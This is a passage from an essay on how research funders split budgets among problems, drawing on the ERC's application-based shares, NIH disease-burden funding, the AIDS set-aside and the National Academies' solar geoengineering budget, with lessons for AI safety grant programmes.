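Equal shares do surprisingly well, partly because the three problems are equally valuable. If the hard problem were worth three times as much, equal shares would achieve about 8 per cent less than the best split. Equal shares also work poorly when the list is long. Ten grants spread over the 68 projects in the security agenda described earlier would give each project about a seventh of a grant.

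Dividing money in proportion to expert scores does worse. In the table, the score is each problem's odds, so the easy problem gets six grants, although the sixth adds less than 2 percentage points. A score can show where the first grant should go, but it doesn't account for how quickly the returns fall. Funders who use scores would do better to ask experts what a second, third and tenth grant would add.

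When legislators fix each problem's share of the budget, the split can be as good or as bad as the politics behind it. The example assumes that a famous accident persuaded legislators to reserve eight of the ten grants for the easy problem. By the time a problem is famous, the first few grants for it have often already produced most of the benefit.

### Paying for applications

Several big funders, including the European Research Council (ERC) and the main Canadian agencies, divide their budgets in proportion to applications, so a field that submits 10 per cent of the applications gets 10 per cent of the money. NIH does much the same by funding roughly the same percentage of proposals from each review panel. The NSF and the British and Australian agencies instead set each field's budget centrally.

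The economists Adda and Ottaviani show that dividing a budget among fields in proportion to the applications they receive gives more money to fields whose proposals are harder to judge. Applying takes time, so researchers apply only if they have a reasonable chance of winning. When reviewers can reliably tell good proposals from bad ones, weaker researchers know they will lose and don't apply. When reviewers disagree, almost anyone might win, so many more people apply and the field gets a larger budget.

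In the extreme case, the reviewers in a field never make a mistake. Suppose a funder pays for 30 per cent of applications, and the field's hundred researchers know exactly where they rank. The bottom 70 don't apply. The funder then pays for nine of the remaining 30 applications, so the next 21 researchers drop out too. This continues until nobody applies and the field gets no money.

A change in how the ERC divided its budget gave the economists a real-world test. Until 2014 the ERC fixed the shares of three broad areas at about 39 per cent for life sciences, 44 per cent for physical sciences and engineering, and 17 per cent for social sciences and humanities. Applications determined only how each area divided its money among its panels. From 2015 all 25 panels competed for a single budget, and each panel's share depended on its applications. Funding for social sciences and humanities then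 rose by 60 per cent, while funding for life sciences fell by 20 per cent.

The economists wanted to test whether disagreement among reviewers explained this, but the ERC doesn't publish reviewers' grades. They instead used about 40,000 grades from the Research Council of Norway, and had software match each proposal to an ERC panel by its text. Reviewers agreed most in areas such as mathematics and astronomy, and least in cultural studies and history. A panel with one standard deviation more disagreement gained about 0.4 standard deviations in budget share, or roughly half a percentage point on a typical share of 4 per cent. That is about €8.5 million a year, given an annual ERC budget of about €1.7 billion.

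The result depends on Norwegian reviewers disagreeing about the same subjects as European ones, which seems plausible but isn't certain. The economists found no sign that the panels' budgets were already diverging before the reform.

The same rule could distort a safety budget. Reviewers can probably agree on which proposal for a faster toxicity test is better, but they would find it much harder to agree on proposals about how an AI system should weigh conflicting human values. The second topic would therefore tend to grow in an application-based programme. It might deserve to grow, but reviewers' disagreement isn't evidence either way. A field could even gain money by choosing careless reviewers, although the quality of the work it funds would suffer.

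Judging everything in one panel creates the opposite problem. When reviewers can't tell which of a field's proposals are better, they sensibly rate each one close to the average, so few stand out as excellent. The field with clearer standards then wins most of the grants. Adda and Ottaviani think this is why basic medical research has a higher success rate at NIH than clinical research. A single broad competition like the Alignment Project may favour neatly defined technical proposals in the same way.

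Adda and Ottaviani would still let applications influence budgets, because formulas based on them respond to demand and leave little room for political meddling. They suggest making budgets less sensitive to applications in the fields where reviewers judge most accurately, so that those fields don't lose money for attracting fewer weak proposals. A safety funder could more simply fix most of each problem's budget in advance and let the rest depend on applications.

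### Money and disease

NIH supports research on hundreds of diseases, so analysts can compare what it spends on each disease with the harm that disease does. They usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by severity.

In 1996 this measure of disease burden explained 39 per cent of the variation in funding between diseases, according to *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011). The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended in 1998 that NIH pay more attention to burden, but by 2006 the share explained had fallen to 33 per cent, according to *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich,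 Gross and colleagues, 2021) put it at 29 per cent for 2019, across 46 conditions, and estimated that a disease with twice the burden of another got about 46 per cent more money.

A disease's funding in 2008 was the best predictor of its funding in 2019, explaining 88 per cent of the variation. That looks like inertia, but funding may also have been stable because disease burdens and scientific opportunities change slowly.

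In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found a still weaker link. Between 1994 and 2019, a disease's share of harm explained on average about 13 per cent of the variation in its share of funding. When they included HIV, which gets a lot of money relative to its burden, almost none of the variation was explained. The studies used different diseases and statistics, so the falling percentages don't form one reliable trend.

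Carter and Gevorkian call the mismatch inefficient, but matching funding perfectly to burden wouldn't be efficient either. Burden roughly measures what a solution is worth. It doesn't measure the odds of finding one, or how much the next grant would add to those NIH already funds. In the three-problem example the burdens are equal, yet the best split is 3, 5 and 2. NIH says it weighs scientific opportunity along with public health needs, which is sensible, but an agency can justify any budget this way if it never shows how it weighed them.

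Sudden funding increases by politicians also cause problems. From 2016, Congress greatly increased funding for Alzheimer's research, although the disease's share of the total disease burden hadn't changed. Carter and Gevorkian report that the rush overloaded NIH staff, and that some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to grants that had little to do with it.

### A tenth for AIDS

The best-known fixed share at NIH was for AIDS. In the early 1990s, when most patients died within a year of diagnosis, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*, Congress and NIH informally agreed that AIDS research should grow in step with the agency's whole budget. The agreement kept AIDS research at its existing share of close to 10 per cent and wasn't based on an estimate of what the research needed. By 2015 that share was worth $3 billion a year.

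Treatment had cut death rates by then, and patient groups and members of Congress asked why AIDS got so much more money than heart disease or Alzheimer's, which killed more people. According to Science's *NIH drops special 10% set-aside for AIDS research*, having to spend the money every year had also led some NIH institutes to stretch the definition of HIV research and others to lower their standards. Congress dropped its instruction to keep the set-aside. In December 2015 NIH's director, Francis Collins, ended the set-aside, calling the argument for keeping it "not a defensible one".

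NIH then compared the grants due for renewal with a new list of priorities and judged that 242 of 832 outside grants, worth $65 million, were of low priority. This is more direct evidence about marginal return than any comparison with burden, because it concerns the weakest work NIH was funding. The evidence is limited, though, since $65 million is only about 2 per cent of $3 billion, and NIH had just written the list it used to judge the grants.

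Supporters of the share made a serious argument that AIDS research had side benefits. The NIH Office of AIDS Research pointed to gains for patients with many other diseases. For example, drugs that block HIV's enzymes opened the way to similar treatments for hepatitis C. Treatment Action Group's *Countering Threats to AIDS Research at NIH* warned that losing the share could damage the basic science behind earlier breakthroughs. That concern was reasonable because the low-priority grants included basic work on viruses and the immune system, where side benefits are most likely.

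But this argument supports funding good basic biology, whatever its label. The researchers could still compete for NIH's general money, though they might face stiffer competition. NIH also kept the $65 million for other AIDS research, and a 1993 law still required a separate AIDS budget, though that budget no longer grew automatically with NIH's.

A problem's current burden can be a misleading guide to how much research it needs. Deaths from AIDS fell partly because research had produced treatments, so a low burden can be a sign that earlier spending worked. A disaster that hasn't happened yet has a recorded burden of zero, so a funder who divided money by past harm would spend nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe until after the first one.

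Funders can check whether a fixed share is the right size without estimating how much harm each problem does or how likely research is to succeed. Every few years, an outside panel could compare the weakest projects funded under each heading with the best projects rejected under the others. If the rejected projects under one heading are clearly better than the funded projects under another, the funder should move money from the second heading to the first. The panel would need reviewers from every field it compares, and it would have to guard against the bias towards tidy proposals.

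### Research on reflecting sunlight

The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) suggested a research budget for solar geoengineering, a field where hardly anyone could estimate the odds of different outcomes. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might reduce some of the dangers of climate change, but it might also damage the ozone layer or disrupt the Indian monsoon. The report called for research that could produce evidence against using the technology as well as for it.

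The committee suggested that the United States spend $100–200 million over five years. At the upper figure, its proposed split works out as follows.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Effects on the climate, health and nature, and technical feasibility | $75 million |
| Social questions, such as public attitudes, justice and international conflict | $37.5 million |
| Goals and the future conditions in which countries might use it | $37.5 million |
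| Held back, to spend as results come in | $50 million |
| Governance and public engagement, on top of the research budget | $40 million |

The committee explained that some topics received larger shares because they cost more to study, not because they matter more. A campaign with aircraft can cost tens of millions of dollars, while computer modelling and most social science are much cheaper. The committee considered every part essential and warned that omitting or delaying any of them would make success less likely. This is close to the case where safety requires solving every problem. For example, a cooling scheme that worked physically would be no use if it started a war over who controls the temperature.

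The committee called its figures a starting point and didn't estimate what the next million dollars would add in each area. It also didn't address whether the money would do more good elsewhere in climate research. Its most useful idea was to hold back a quarter of the budget.

In the three-problem example, the funder can do better by holding some grants in reserve. Suppose it awards seven grants, waits for the results, and gives the other three only to problems that remain unsolved. If the benefits add up, the best opening split is 2, 4 and 1, and the average number of solutions rises from 1.74 to 1.92. If safety requires all three solutions, the best opening split is 1, 3 and 3, and the chance of complete success rises from 15.2 to 24.4 per cent. Both gains are larger than any the funder could achieve by fine-tuning a split fixed at the start. However, the first results must arrive in time,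 and the funder must be able to tell whether a problem is solved.

The National Academies committee also wanted regular checkpoints and "exit ramps" so that funders could stop some or all of the research. It would limit each outdoor experiment to releasing 1,000 kilograms of material, and all experiments worldwide to 10,000 kilograms a year. For comparison, an aircraft in trouble can dump 53,000 kilograms of fuel. Larger experiments would have to wait for a review, to be held within five years.

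The report is much vaguer about exit ramps. It lists who should decide to abandon the technology, and on what evidence, as topics for research. Funders could instead adopt a stop rule, such as ending work on a method if several independent climate models agree that every practical version of it would seriously weaken the monsoon. Without such a rule, researchers whose careers depend on the programme would have a lot of influence over whether it continues.

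The proposed budget amounts to $20–40 million a year, or 2–4 per cent of what the US government spent in 2019 on climate research other than satellites. The committee kept it small partly because it feared that research would create pressure to use the technology. It also wanted spending to start low because there weren't yet enough trained people to use more.

POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, reports that public funders worldwide spent about $170 million on the subject between 2007 and 2025. That is less than the committee's upper figure for one country over five years. Commercial and philanthropic funders provided more than $60 million in 2025 alone.

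When private money is growing this quickly, public funders should pay for research that a company developing the technology has little reason to fund, such as work on governance and detection. In Britain, ARIA funds governance studies alongside the science in its £56.8 million climate-cooling programme (ARIA, *Who decides?*, 2026). The European Union is offering €35 million for research on how to detect someone else's attempt to cool the climate (Mathur, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*, 2026).

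In the three-problem example, spending by other funders can greatly change the best way to divide the budget. If a company were already paying for three grants on the easy problem, and their benefits added to those of public grants, the public funder should give that problem nothing and put five of its ten grants into each of the other two.
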